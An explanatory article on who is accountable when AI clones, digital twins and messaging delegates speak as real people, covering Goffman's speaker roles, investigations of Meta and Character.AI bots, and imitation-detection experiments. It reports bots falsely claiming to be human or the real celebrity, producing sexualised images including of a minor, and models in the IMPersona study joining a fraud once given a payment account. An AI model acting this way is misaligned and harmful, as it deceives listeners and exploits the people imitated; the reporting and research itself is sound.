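# Accountability when an AI assistant speaks in the voice of a real person

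## What it means for an AI to speak as a particular person

An AI system speaks as a particular person when it produces words under that person's name, in that person's voice or manner, or from that person's account. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this easy. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can continue almost any text in almost any style. A company, or a person with an archive of old messages, can therefore have one answer questions roughly as a given author, coach, colleague or dead relative might have.

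The products go by several names, including AI clone, digital twin and digital duplicate. In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) proposed the term "mimetic model" for an algorithm that learns from one individual's data and then simulates that individual's behaviour in new situations. Unlike older kinds of fakery such as a deepfake video, which shows a fixed performance that its maker worked out beforehand, a mimetic model generates new replies to whoever uses it. Most of the subject's difficulties arise because the person in whose name the model replies has usually never seen the reply.

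### Three arrangements

An authorised clone is an imitation that the named person agreed to. In June 2025 Google Labs, the company's outlet for experimental products, released a chatbot "Portrait" of Kim Scott, who wrote the management book *Radical Candor* and worked with Google to build the chatbot. According to *Portraits* (Kumar, 2025), it uses Google's Gemini model, draws on Scott's own content and speaks in her voice through an illustrated avatar. The relationship coach Matthew Hussey has a similar chatbot on a platform called Delphi, based on 17 years of his material. Hussey named it "Matthew AI", hoping to manage expectations about what it could do, according to Fast Company's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots* (2025).

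Grammarly's Expert Review is a commercial example of unauthorised imitation. It attached the names of real writers and scholars to AI feedback without asking them. In other cases, the person imitated has died and cannot be asked. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of the dead, cites Joshua Barbeau's first-hand account from 2021 of using a chatbot to talk to his dead fiancée.

A delegate writes or speaks to other people as its user. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, draft and send texts through the Messages app on a Mac. In one of OpenAI's suggested prompts, listed in MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026), the user asks ChatGPT to check their calendar and reply to a contact with some free evenings for dinner. The contact receives the reply as a text from the user. Sataua (2026) points out in *ChatGPT can now search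 years of your texts* that the user has to approve the plugin's access, but the other people in those conversations do not.

People use "in the style of", "on behalf of" and "as" loosely when describing AI assistants, but the phrases mean different things. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph in Hemingway's style gets a pastiche, and nobody who knows where it came from supposes that Hemingway held the view in it. Someone who writes on another person's behalf claims that person's authority but doesn't need to imitate their manner. A secretary who writes "Ms Lee can see you on Tuesday" speaks for Lee without pretending to be Lee. To speak as someone is to say "I" under that person's name. The Messages plugin does this while also running the user's errand, so it speaks both on the user's behalf and as the user. A pastiche also speaks as the author if it is written in the first person and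 has the author's name above it.

### How developers build an imitation

The simplest way to make a chatbot speak as a particular person is to instruct it to. A chatbot generates each reply from a prompt, which is all the text the model receives beforehand, and whoever runs the chatbot can put instructions at the top that the listener never sees. For a famous person, the name may be enough, since the model has already learned from writing by and about them. Bukingolts (2025), in *Mimetic AI Systems*, observes that models imitate people more accurately the more often those people appear in the training data, but can also imitate someone absent from it if the operator supplies samples.

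*AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a research prototype for digital twins and prints its template for such directions in full. The template tells the model to keep its replies consistent with an approved summary of the persona and its memories, to claim no expertise or experiences beyond that summary, and to answer truthfully if anyone asks whether it is an AI. Such directions influence a model, but it may not always follow them. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) forbade repeated messages in the prompt of an imitation they built, and the model repeated itself anyway. They argue that limits on what a clone may do need separate controls outside the prompt, because users can find wordings that get a model to ignore its instructions.

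A prompt also has limited room, so ten years of someone's messages will not fit. Retrieval software works around this limit by cutting the archive into short pieces and indexing them by meaning. When a new message comes in, the software finds the pieces closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt, so the model has relevant samples of how the person talks.

Wellyanto and colleagues, for example, built an imitation of their paper's lead author for the Personal Imitation Game, in which friends try to tell a real person from an impostor in a text chat. The imitation drew on an archive of 434,085 messages sent on six platforms between 2013 and 2024. The software divided the archive into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and retrieved the 50 most relevant chunks for each reply. It added the results of a personality test put into words, a description of the author's writing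 habits, and a 2,400-word autobiography he had written in an hour. The full prompt was about 31,000 tokens long, including about 25,000 tokens of old messages and 1,500 of instructions. Each call to the model cost 3.9 cents. The system also paused before answering and simulated typing at 40 words a minute.

The team trained no model and needed no special hardware, so a motivated amateur could use the method. The author had sent only 38.9% of the messages in the archive. The rest came from friends, colleagues and former partners, and none of the 2,949 correspondents had explicitly agreed to this use of their messages.

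Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's writing, adjusting its internal numbers until the person's manner becomes part of the model, whereas retrieval only supplies notes for each reply. Which works better seems to depend on what one wants to copy. Wellyanto and colleagues cite two earlier projects. In IMPersona, fine-tuning beat prompting. In the Individual Turing Test, fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while methods based on retrieval and memory did better on the person's opinions and preferences. If this trade-off holds generally, the clone that sounds most like an adviser may be a poor guide to what the adviser thinks.

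Speech synthesis adds the voice. Bukingolts notes that by 2020, software could clone a voice from fifteen seconds of audio. In a system that writes its reply before reading it aloud, synthesis does not change the words, so a perfect copy of Scott's voice would sound as warm when the reply is a mistake as when it is good advice.

None of these methods copies everything about a person. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) conjectures that style and disposition are easy to reproduce and enough to satisfy strangers in a short exchange. Brunet suggests that memory and a grasp of the situation are harder to reproduce, and that the hardest is the way a person keeps changing as events with real consequences happen to them. This is a hypothesis to test, but it fits the way people build these systems, since an archive that stops in 2024 doesn't record how its owner's views have changed since.

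### A customised assistant and a copy of its user

Many assistants now track their users' tastes and habits, but most don't imitate anyone. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish "personalized" agents, which are tools customised for a person, from "personal" agents, which replicate that person's voice, reasoning and identity in conversation. An assistant that books vegetarian restaurants because its user is vegetarian is personalized, while one that declines a steakhouse invitation with the user's usual joke and excuse is personal, at least for that message.

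Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, put the boundary in much the same place, saying that an assistant that carries out tasks becomes a twin once its actions rest on a model of how the user thinks or communicates. They illustrate the risk with an invented designer, Maya, who uses a product to create an AI version of herself from her emails, meeting transcripts, calendar and past decisions. It drafts replies and eventually sits in on minor meetings. Clients like the quick answers, but it also commits Maya to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated outright. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) mentions platforms that already offer to create clones of their users to take over tasks.

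This boundary, though, matters less to the listener than it first appears to. The Messages plugin doesn't have to write like its user at all, because the account identifies the sender. "Tuesday or Thursday works for me" has no distinctive style, but when it comes from a friend's account, it is still the friend's message. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe chess engines trained to play like specific human players, and such an engine can closely resemble the player it imitates without speaking for anyone. Resembling a person and speaking as that person are separate properties, so rules written for one can fail to cover the other.

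Some cases are less clear. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask, without answering, whether it is deceptive to reply to email through a model of oneself that has been secretly set to be more polite than one is, and whether this is any worse than following a manual on polite writing.

### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguishes three roles that the word "speaker" can cover. The animator physically produces the utterance, the author selects the sentiments and the words that express them, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles. Goffman's exceptions include someone reading a deposition aloud and an interpreter translating a speech that a speechwriter wrote for the original speaker.

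Suppose a well-known management coach has authorised a chatbot clone that speaks in a synthetic version of the coach's voice. A listener asks it about an impossible deadline, and it replies, "I would tell your boss today."

The animator is the speech software and the loudspeaker in the listener's phone. Goffman thought of the animator as a sounding box, a function more than a social role, so a machine can easily fill that function. Authorship is harder to assign. The model generated the words from directions that the chatbot's operator wrote and passages that the coach wrote about other people's problems, and no human being chose this sentence. The word "I" refers to the coach as the principal, but the coach has not read the sentence, knows nothing of this boss and might think the advice rash. The coach did agree to the clone, but whether that commits a person to everything the clone says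 is an open question that grammar can't settle. The company running the chatbot could take responsibility for the advice instead, as a newspaper does for an unsigned editorial, but nothing in the sentence refers to the company.

*Participation* (2004), a handbook chapter on Goffman's scheme, describes the principal as the party socially responsible for what is said. It also lists a fourth role, the figure, which is a character depicted in someone else's talk. An actor who plays Churchill presents a figure, and no one holds Churchill responsible for the lines. A company that calls its imitation entertainment, or merely "inspired by" someone, is in effect claiming that the named person is a figure. But a listener who takes the same imitation's advice as coming from that person is treating the person as the principal.

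A named person can also become the principal afterwards, by endorsing what the AI said. In *Now You Can Talk Radical Candor 24/7 With the Kim Scott Portrait*, Scott tells readers that a chat with the Portrait is not the same as a conversation with her. She then says that her son argued with it for an hour about some of her rules, and comments on its advice to him, "I couldn't have said it better myself". That remark makes the advice hers, but she could make it only because she had heard about the argument. Scott agreed to the Portrait because she doesn't have time to talk to everyone who asks, so she must also lack the time to read most of what it tells them.

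When an AI acts as a user's delegate, who counts as the principal depends on a setting. By default, the Messages plugin needs the user's approval before it sends anything. A user who reads and approves a text is its principal even if the model wrote every word, like an executive signing a letter that someone else drafted. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* explains that users can also let messages go out automatically, though MacRumors reports that OpenAI warns against standing approval. The recipient sees the same text whether or not the user reviewed it first.

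People have long delivered words that others wrote, mostly without harm. When a press secretary delivers speechwriters' words for an office, everyone in the room knows it. According to *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of workplace talk, generative AI brings the same split between speaker and writer into ordinary exchanges, where people assume that whoever sends the words also composed them, and no podium or job title signals otherwise. The same problem arises in academic publishing. In *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026) use Goffman's roles to work out who is responsible for a paper that an AI helped to write.

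### The parties, and what is at issue between them

Four parties recur in these cases. The named person is the real individual in whose name, voice or manner the AI speaks. The listener hears or reads the words and may rely on them. The deployer puts the imitation in front of listeners, and the developer makes the underlying model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe similar roles, which they call target, interactor, operator and creator, but their creator is whoever builds the imitation itself, now often a deployer working with someone else's model. One party can fill two of these roles. Google is both developer and deployer of the Scott Portrait, and someone who lets ChatGPT answer their texts is both the deployer and the named person.

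The first dispute is over what the listener must be told, and it involves two kinds of disclosure. AI disclosure means telling the listener that a machine is speaking. Attribution disclosure means telling the listener whether the named person agreed to the imitation and whether that person approved the specific words. The name "Matthew AI" discloses the machine but not whether Hussey has seen a given answer. The *AI YOU Town* template requires the AI to admit it is a machine only when somebody asks. McIlroy-Young and colleagues find that many of their concerns remain even when everyone knows which speakers are models and whom they imitate.

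When an AI speaks as a particular person, someone has to be accountable for what it says. Wellyanto and colleagues ask who is legally responsible if a clone publishes something defamatory, and who owns the revenue if it enters into contracts. In Maya's case, Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that Maya might be blamed because the twin acted as her, while the platform might deny responsibility because the model was shaped by her data.

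The remaining problem is trust, which also affects people who never use an imitation. A personal message has always been some evidence that its sender took the trouble to write it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that this effort signals commitment to a relationship, and that the signal would work differently depending on whether senders flag the messages their models wrote or leave it ambiguous. If they leave it ambiguous, a friend who still writes every word has no easy way to show it.

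## What investigators have found in products in use

Much of the public evidence about these products comes from journalists, lawyers and scholars who questioned the chatbots themselves. Their reports show what a particular bot wrote on a particular day and how the company responded to complaints. They provide much less evidence of how many people used the same bot, because the companies hold the usage records.

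### Celebrity chatbots on Meta's platforms

Meta gives users a tool to build chatbots and share them publicly. In August 2025, Reuters reported finding dozens of flirtatious bots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and others without their permission (*Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*).

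The agency tested the bots for several weeks. According to its full story, carried by KSL, the bots often insisted that they were the real actors and singers. They routinely made sexual advances and often proposed meeting in person. One Swift bot, after learning that the tester was single, suggested a love story between him and "a certain blonde singer". When the tester asked for intimate pictures, the adult bots produced photorealistic images of their namesakes in bathtubs or lingerie. Users could also publish bots of child celebrities. One bot imitating the actor Walker Scobell, then 16, produced a lifelike shirtless picture of him when the tester asked to see him at the beach.

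Grammarly attached the names in its Expert Review, whereas users made many of the Meta bots. However, a product leader in Meta's generative AI division made at least three of them, including two Swift "parodies", and also imitated the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Her involvement weakens any argument that Meta only supplied the tool. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said she made her bots for product testing, but the public could use them, and they recorded more than 10 million interactions in total. That total includes her invented characters, such as a dominatrix and a "Roman Empire Simulator", so it doesn't measure the audience for the celebrity imitations alone.

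Meta took down the employee's bots soon after Reuters began trying them, and deleted about a dozen celebrity bots shortly before the story appeared. Stone declined to comment on the removals.

He did defend the general practice, saying that Meta's rules prohibit "direct impersonation" but that the celebrity characters were acceptable as long as the company had labelled them as parodies. Reuters found some without the label. The defence is weak even for labelled bots, because the label presents Swift as a figure, in Goffman's sense, while a bot that insists it really is Swift presents her as the principal. A listener then has to decide whether to believe the label or what the bot says.

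Meta's policies already banned intimate images of public figures, and Stone blamed the lingerie pictures on the company's failure to enforce that ban. Meta did not accept, however, that a labelled bot claiming to be Swift broke any rule.

The company had already had a warning about celebrity voices in April 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on explicit chats between Meta's bots and reporters posing as minors. Jackson (2025), summarising those tests for the technology site eWeek, wrote that the bots had used celebrity voices, including John Cena's and Kristen Bell's, for sexual fantasies involving minors.

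### Imitations of the dead on Character.AI

Character.AI lets users create chatbots of real or fictional people. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide shortly after exchanging messages with a Character.AI bot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. In March 2025, she discovered that the platform was hosting a bot of her son.

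Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*, reported that Garcia's lawyers found several more bots with Setzer's name and picture through a simple search. Some of the bots' automatic messages joked that he had an AI girlfriend, and one read "help me". Fortune, which published the article, reviewed the accounts and messages itself. The lawyers also said that the bots tried to imitate his personality and that one offered calls in his voice.

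These bots could harm Setzer's family even if every visitor knew he was dead and nobody mistook the bots for him. The family would still have found strangers making an imitation of him talk. Disclosing that the bots were AI would not have helped, because the family objected to the imitation's existence.

Character.AI replied that the bots violated its terms of service and that it had removed them. It said users create hundreds of thousands of new characters every day, and that it moderates them proactively and in response to reports. It also keeps blocklists, which it regularly expands, to stop users from creating certain characters. A blocklist can only stop names and likenesses that someone has thought to add, so it is a poor defence for most private people. But the company already knew about Setzer, because it had been fighting a lawsuit over his death for five months. It had also seen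 the problem before, when the BBC found bots on the platform that imitated two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

### Asking a bot whether it is human

The Foundation for Information Policy Research, an independent body that studies technology and society, published a simpler test in late 2026. In *The Ticker Tape*, the law scholar Andelka Phillips describes asking seven chatbots on five companion platforms whether they were human. She ran the test on 2 and 7 November and kept screenshots.

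Five of the seven claimed to be human, or mostly human. On Character.AI, a bot playing Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". Pi, an assistant that does not play a character, said it was an AI. Two bots on a platform called Nastia gave contradictory answers. One said it was "not quite human" and the other called itself "fully flesh and blood", so if Nastia has a rule about this question, at least one of the bots did not follow it.

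Wilde was the only real person among the characters, and since he died in 1900, few listeners will think they are really talking to him. Someone who starts a chat with Wilde may also want the bot to stay in character. The reply matters more as evidence about safeguards such as the *AI YOU Town* template, which relies on a listener asking whether the speaker is an AI and getting a true answer. On Character.AI, a listener could ask outright and still get a false answer. Phillips chose the bots herself and asked each only a question or two, so her test shows that such denials happen but not how often.

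Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection about three weeks before Phillips tested the Wilde bot. It also faces several lawsuits, including suits by Kentucky and Pennsylvania. Phillips is concerned that the company might sell or license the sensitive conversations it has collected. A buyer would hold what people had told an imitation in confidence, and those people would have had no say in the sale.

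### Clones of chief executives

Consent removes some of these problems. In May 2026, SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, described two AI clones of chief executives. Sam Sidhu of Customers Bank had used an AI version of himself to deliver prepared remarks on an earnings call, where a company discusses its results with investors. Meta was developing an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to communicate directly with employees.

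The two designs raise different questions about accountability. The bank's clone did little more than read prepared remarks aloud. The bank could check every word beforehand, so any wrong figure would have come from the script. An AI Zuckerberg that answers employees' questions would compose its replies as it went, and Zuckerberg, like Scott with her Portrait, would not have time to read most of them.

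Kenny Pyle, SHRM's lead technology analyst, asked whom an employee should follow when advice from Meta's AI clone of Mark Zuckerberg differs from a manager's. A company could answer that the clone has no authority to give instructions, but Pyle wondered whether a clone that offered no meaningful guidance would be more than a mascot. Meta's difficulty is that employees have no reason to consult the clone unless its answers have some connection to what Zuckerberg wants.

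SHRM also warned that employees may feel more distant from a leader when they learn that a replica delivered the message. That is plausible, but the article includes no survey or other measurement to support it. It also leaves out when the bank's listeners learned they were hearing a clone.

### ChatGPT in other people's conversations

OpenAI's Messages plugin lets an assistant read and send messages in conversations that belong partly to other people. According to KNTS's *ChatGPT can now read and send your Apple Messages on Mac*, it works in the Work and Codex modes of the ChatGPT app on Apple silicon Macs. Setup requires the user to grant several permissions, including access to the whole disk. MacRumors reported on 27 October that OpenAI had added a similar plugin that can read and send email through iCloud Mail.

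The main objection concerns the user's correspondents, who have no say in whether the user installs the plugin. Once it is installed, ChatGPT can search messages that both people wrote, perhaps years earlier, when neither expected it to read them. The other person isn't notified, so they can't object or write more guardedly. The security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua that his correspondents would never learn that he had "a third party inside that application". The privacy company Proton also warned that the plugin affects people who never use ChatGPT. Wellyanto and colleagues write that the strongest public objection to one release of this kind was made on behalf of conversation partners who had never agreed to it.

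Apple's end-to-end encryption does not answer the objection, because it protects a message only while it travels between devices. The message has to become readable when it arrives, and the plugin reads it there. Walsh compared the result to spyware.

Dave Richardson, the chief technology officer of the security company Lookout, thought the comparison to spyware was "a little too strong". Spyware steals information without the user's permission, he said, while this feature is off until the user turns it on. He still saw a "significant risk" to a channel that people have considered secure. Anyone could already screenshot a private text or paste it into ChatGPT, but Walsh argued that a screenshot is one person betraying another's trust, whereas the plugin lets a third party into the conversation. The plugin also makes searching years of messages as easy as asking a question.

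OpenAI defends the access as narrow, saying that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, builds no index of the archive and by default stores its conversations on the user's computer. If the user chooses to store a ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, any texts quoted in it go there too, and may affect what ChatGPT remembers about the user. These limits reduce how much OpenAI receives, which addresses the fear of mass collection. They don't address the objection about consent, because only the user, not the correspondent, controls these settings. The law firm Holland & Hart advises lawyers to discuss the issue with clients and to avoid texting about highly sensitive matters.

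Public debate about ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin has mostly been about its reading messages, but it also writes them. Users can waive the usual confirmation for a particular chat, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), which means they approve messages before they are written. According to KNTS, OpenAI's guide also lists a known issue in which tasks running with full access may not show the confirmation at all. A friend could then receive a text from the user's account that the user had never read, even though the user hadn't waived confirmation. Holland & Hart recommends that lawyers keep approval for each message switched on, but this only helps if the confirmation appears.

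### Written rules and observed behaviour

Both Meta and Character.AI had rules that covered at least some of the bots described above. Character.AI's terms already barred the Setzer bots, but the company failed to enforce them. Meta didn't enforce its ban on intimate images, and its parody exception permitted bots that claimed to be the real star. Reuters had also reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed bots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Stone said that this material was an error and that Meta was revising the document.

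OpenAI covers the subject in two documents. Its usage policies set out what customers may do with its products. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, summarised the policies in April 2026 as prohibiting impersonation content, fake identity profiles and deceptive material that misrepresents facts. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) explained that it leaves some misuse, such as scams, to the usage policies because these violations depend on how people use a text after the model has written it, which the model often has no information about. The explanation fits imitation well. The model may write the same paragraph of advice in a famous coach's voice for someone who keeps it in a private chat, where it is harmless pastiche, and for someone who puts it on a website that pretends to be the coach's,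 where it is deceptive.

The same edition sets out an order of authority. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then the instructions of the company that builds a product on the model (which OpenAI calls the developer, though here it is usually the deployer), and then those of the user. The model is supposed to follow the company's instructions unless they conflict with a higher rule. OpenAI also notes that when another company's software calls the model, the model cannot detect whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees. This makes it hard for the model to judge whether anyone is being misled. Under the Spec, when users supply text to translate or summarise, the model should assume that they have the right to do so. OpenAI relies on its terms of use to protect other people's rights in these cases, which leaves the user to consider what correspondents would accept.

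On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It announced them in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. The friend who receives a text from ChatGPT is affected, so care gives the model a reason to consider that friend. It does not settle whether the friend should be told who wrote the text, since there may be no agreed social norm to follow. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), does not list the imitation of real people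 among the changes.

Two of the changes affect delegates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that OpenAI had moved its principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. The 2025 edition listed sending an email as a side effect that may be impossible to reverse. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he noted that it may make little practical difference given what users could already do. He also quoted a new passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility, but it should not treat its guess about the user's later view as a decision the user has made. The sender gets a chance to reconsider but still makes the decision, so the recipient benefits only if the sender has second thoughts.

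Mowshowitz reads the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A rule can state in advance what a bot must answer when someone asks whether it is human, whereas a model that relies on character has to detect when a listener has stopped playing along. None of the tests described above examined Claude under its own name, so they give no evidence about which approach protects listeners better.

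Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's caveat that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The edition from a year earlier included the same caveat. *SpecEval* (2025) tried to measure such gaps across the industry. It tested 16 models from six developers with prompts aimed at more than 100 statements in developers' published specifications, used other models to judge the answers, and found inconsistencies of up to 20 per cent. The models are now old and the test did not focus on imitation, but the results are a reason to check products as well as policies.

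### How many listeners, and what they lost

Investigators look for bad cases, so finding dozens of celebrity bots does not show what share of all bots they make up. That share can't be worked out from Character.AI's figure of hundreds of thousands of new characters a day either, because the company didn't say how many depict real people. One person can account for many of Meta's 10 million interactions, so that figure does not show how many people were involved.

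Press coverage can make a single finding look like many. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Its entry *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* lists at least thirty articles, but nearly all of them repeat or discuss the same Reuters investigation. The number of articles therefore reflects editors' interest in celebrities such as Taylor Swift. AI wrote the entry's summary and classified the harm.

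The tests also show little about whether users believe the bots. A reporter who asks a Swift bot whether it is real already knows the answer. The transcript proves that the bot claimed to be real, but the reporter can't tell whether ordinary users laughed at the claim, played along or believed it.

There is even less evidence of loss. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, told Reuters that bots claiming to be real celebrities could encourage obsessive fans and put performers in danger. His concern is reasonable given the history of stalking, but it is a prediction. Reuters did document the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive difficulties, who had a fatal fall while travelling to New York after a Meta chatbot asked him to visit. The bot was a variant of a persona Meta had earlier created with Kendall Jenner. The report on the celebrity bots does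 not say that he expected to meet Jenner, so his death is much clearer evidence of the danger of bots inviting people to meet someone who does not exist than of the danger of bots imitating real people.

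## Experiments on whether listeners can tell, and whether the imitation is faithful

Unlike reporters, experimenters can test whether an imitation fools people by hiding the answer from the judges. They have studied both whether listeners can tell the imitation from the person and whether the imitation says what the person would say, two questions that are easily confused. Fooling listeners is only weak evidence that an imitation is faithful, because people can recognise a friend's jokes and spelling without knowing what the friend thinks about the matter at hand.

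Brunet also distinguishes resembling a particular person from seeming human. A chatbot with an invented personality can seem human without resembling any particular person, so the many published results on whether AI can pass as human provide little evidence on either question.

### The Personal Imitation Game

In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a woman and with a man who pretends to be her. A machine then takes the man's place. Wellyanto and colleagues kept this three-party structure in the Personal Imitation Game. The interrogator chats in one room with the target, someone the interrogator knows, and an impersonator trying to pass as the target. After at most ten minutes, the interrogator has to say which is which.

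Since all three know one another, an interrogator could ask what the target gave them for their birthday. To prevent this, the researchers set a topic for each round, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Anyone who asked unrelated personal questions would lose the round's prize money.

They first ran the game with people only, in ten groups of three. Interrogators picked the right player in 17 of 30 rounds (56.7 per cent). Those who picked the wrong one still rated their confidence at 72 per cent on average. Knowing each other well didn't reliably help. The closest group never identified the target, while two other close groups did so every time, perhaps because close friends are better at both judging and mimicking each other.

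The researchers then tested their imitation of the lead author on 20 of his friends, who had known him for between two and thirteen years. They recruited the friends in pairs and did not tell them that an AI was involved. In the first round, the AI took the author's place. One friend tried to impersonate him, and the other had to say which player was really him, although neither was. The guessing friend chose the AI in 7 of 10 games. The second round had only human players, to keep up the deception. In the third, each friend separately had to tell the real author from the AI, and they chose the author in 13 of 20 games.

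Random guessing could easily have produced any of these rates. Ten tosses of a fair coin split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about 34 per cent of the time. For a split of 13 to 7 or more uneven in twenty tosses, the probability is about 26 per cent, and for the 17 to 13 split in the human games it is 58 per cent. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5 per cent, which would have taken 9 rounds out of 10 or 15 out of 20.

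The friends may have been doing better than guessing. An interrogator who can't tell the author from the AI will be right about half the time, so a perfect imitation would give a result close to chance. But in a study this small, a merely good imitation could give the same result. With 13 correct answers out of 20, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 43 and 82 per cent. That range includes both an AI as convincing as the author himself and one that his friends recognise about four times in five.

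Before revealing the deception, the researchers asked the 20 friends whether any player might have been an AI, and 6 said they had suspected it. This isn't a detection rate, and it has no chance level for comparison. The question itself suggested the idea and covered the whole session, and nobody measured how many people would have suspected an AI after playing only with humans. The 14 who suspected nothing are somewhat better evidence that the system passed as human.

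The design also makes it hard to compare the first round with the third. By the third, everyone had read the AI's messages, half had spent a round impersonating the author, and the author was answering two chats at once. He had also helped build the system, supplied its data and drawn the judges from his friends.

The imitation ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much stronger models now exist, so an imitation built today might do much better. Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because Google has deprecated the model and the team destroyed the message archive at the end of the study.

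The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. They thought the AI had the author's style but overdid it. One complained about the emojis, and another noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, when the author usually saves it for the end. The AI was weaker on content. One friend recognized the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't follow up on it. Another friend called the player incompetent, got no reply, and said the real author "would've pushed back". Wellyanto and colleagues think their prompt may be partly responsible, since it included an instruction to stay on topic.

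### Judges who know the person and judges who don't

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler design with more people. Each of 114 participants had three-minute chats with one partner at a time, either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person, and then judged which it was. The researchers built imitations of 12 people. The best system was a small model fine-tuned on the person's messages and connected to an organised memory of the person's life. It passed as the person in 44 per cent of chats. The best system that relied on prompting, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed in 25 per cent.

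These figures should be compared with 71 per cent, the rate at which the real people passed. In nearly three chats out of ten, participants who knew they might be talking to a machine mistook their own acquaintance for one. So someone who still writes every message personally may have trouble convincing friends of it, at least once they have reason to doubt.

How often participants texted with the person and how much experience they had with AI predicted whether they could spot the AI, but closeness alone did not. Even friends and siblings struggled if they seldom texted. Some participants succeeded by asking about a current event, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their partner was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" failed because the models stayed in character, as most of the companion bots in Phillips's test did. The halftime show question probably no longer works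 either, now that assistants can search the web, and a delegate with access to its user's calendar may well answer correctly when asked where the user is.

Fine-tuning cost less than $5 in computing, and 500 examples were enough to match the best prompted system. Shi and colleagues also found that every model they tested would eventually take part in a fraud, for instance by asking the imitated person's mother for money after an invented car accident. Many of the models refused a direct instruction to do this but asked for money once the researchers gave them the name of a payment account.

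In both of these experiments, the judges knew the person. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges who knew the person with judges who didn't. A volunteer gave the researchers about ten years of private messages, which they used to build five imitations with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 60 questions, half about everyday matters and half about opinions, the judges saw the volunteer's real reply mixed in with replies from the five imitations. They ranked all six by how likely the volunteer was to have written them.

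Seven judges who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and background, preferred some of the imitations to the real replies.

The strangers didn't know the volunteer, so they could only judge which reply someone with that profile would plausibly write, and producing plausible replies is what language models do best. A real person's answer may be odder than the imitation. With one volunteer and twelve judges, the experiment can't show how large the gap between friends and strangers usually is. Still, it supports Brunet's argument that how convincing an imitation is always depends partly on who is judging and for how long.

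Most people who use a celebrity bot or an expert's clone are strangers in this sense. They may have read Kim Scott's book but have never exchanged texts with her. They are also less suspicious than the participants in these experiments, whose task was to pick out the real person. People in ordinary conversation assume that others are who they say they are, so Wellyanto and colleagues expect an imitation that passes a test like theirs to fool people more easily in everyday life.

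### Cloned voices

Hearing the imitation speak gives a listener more evidence than text does, but it doesn't help much. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service, using two recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely said yes when the clips came from two real people with similar voices, so they weren't just saying yes to everything.

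Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge. The clips averaged about five seconds, so a listener might do better on a long phone call.

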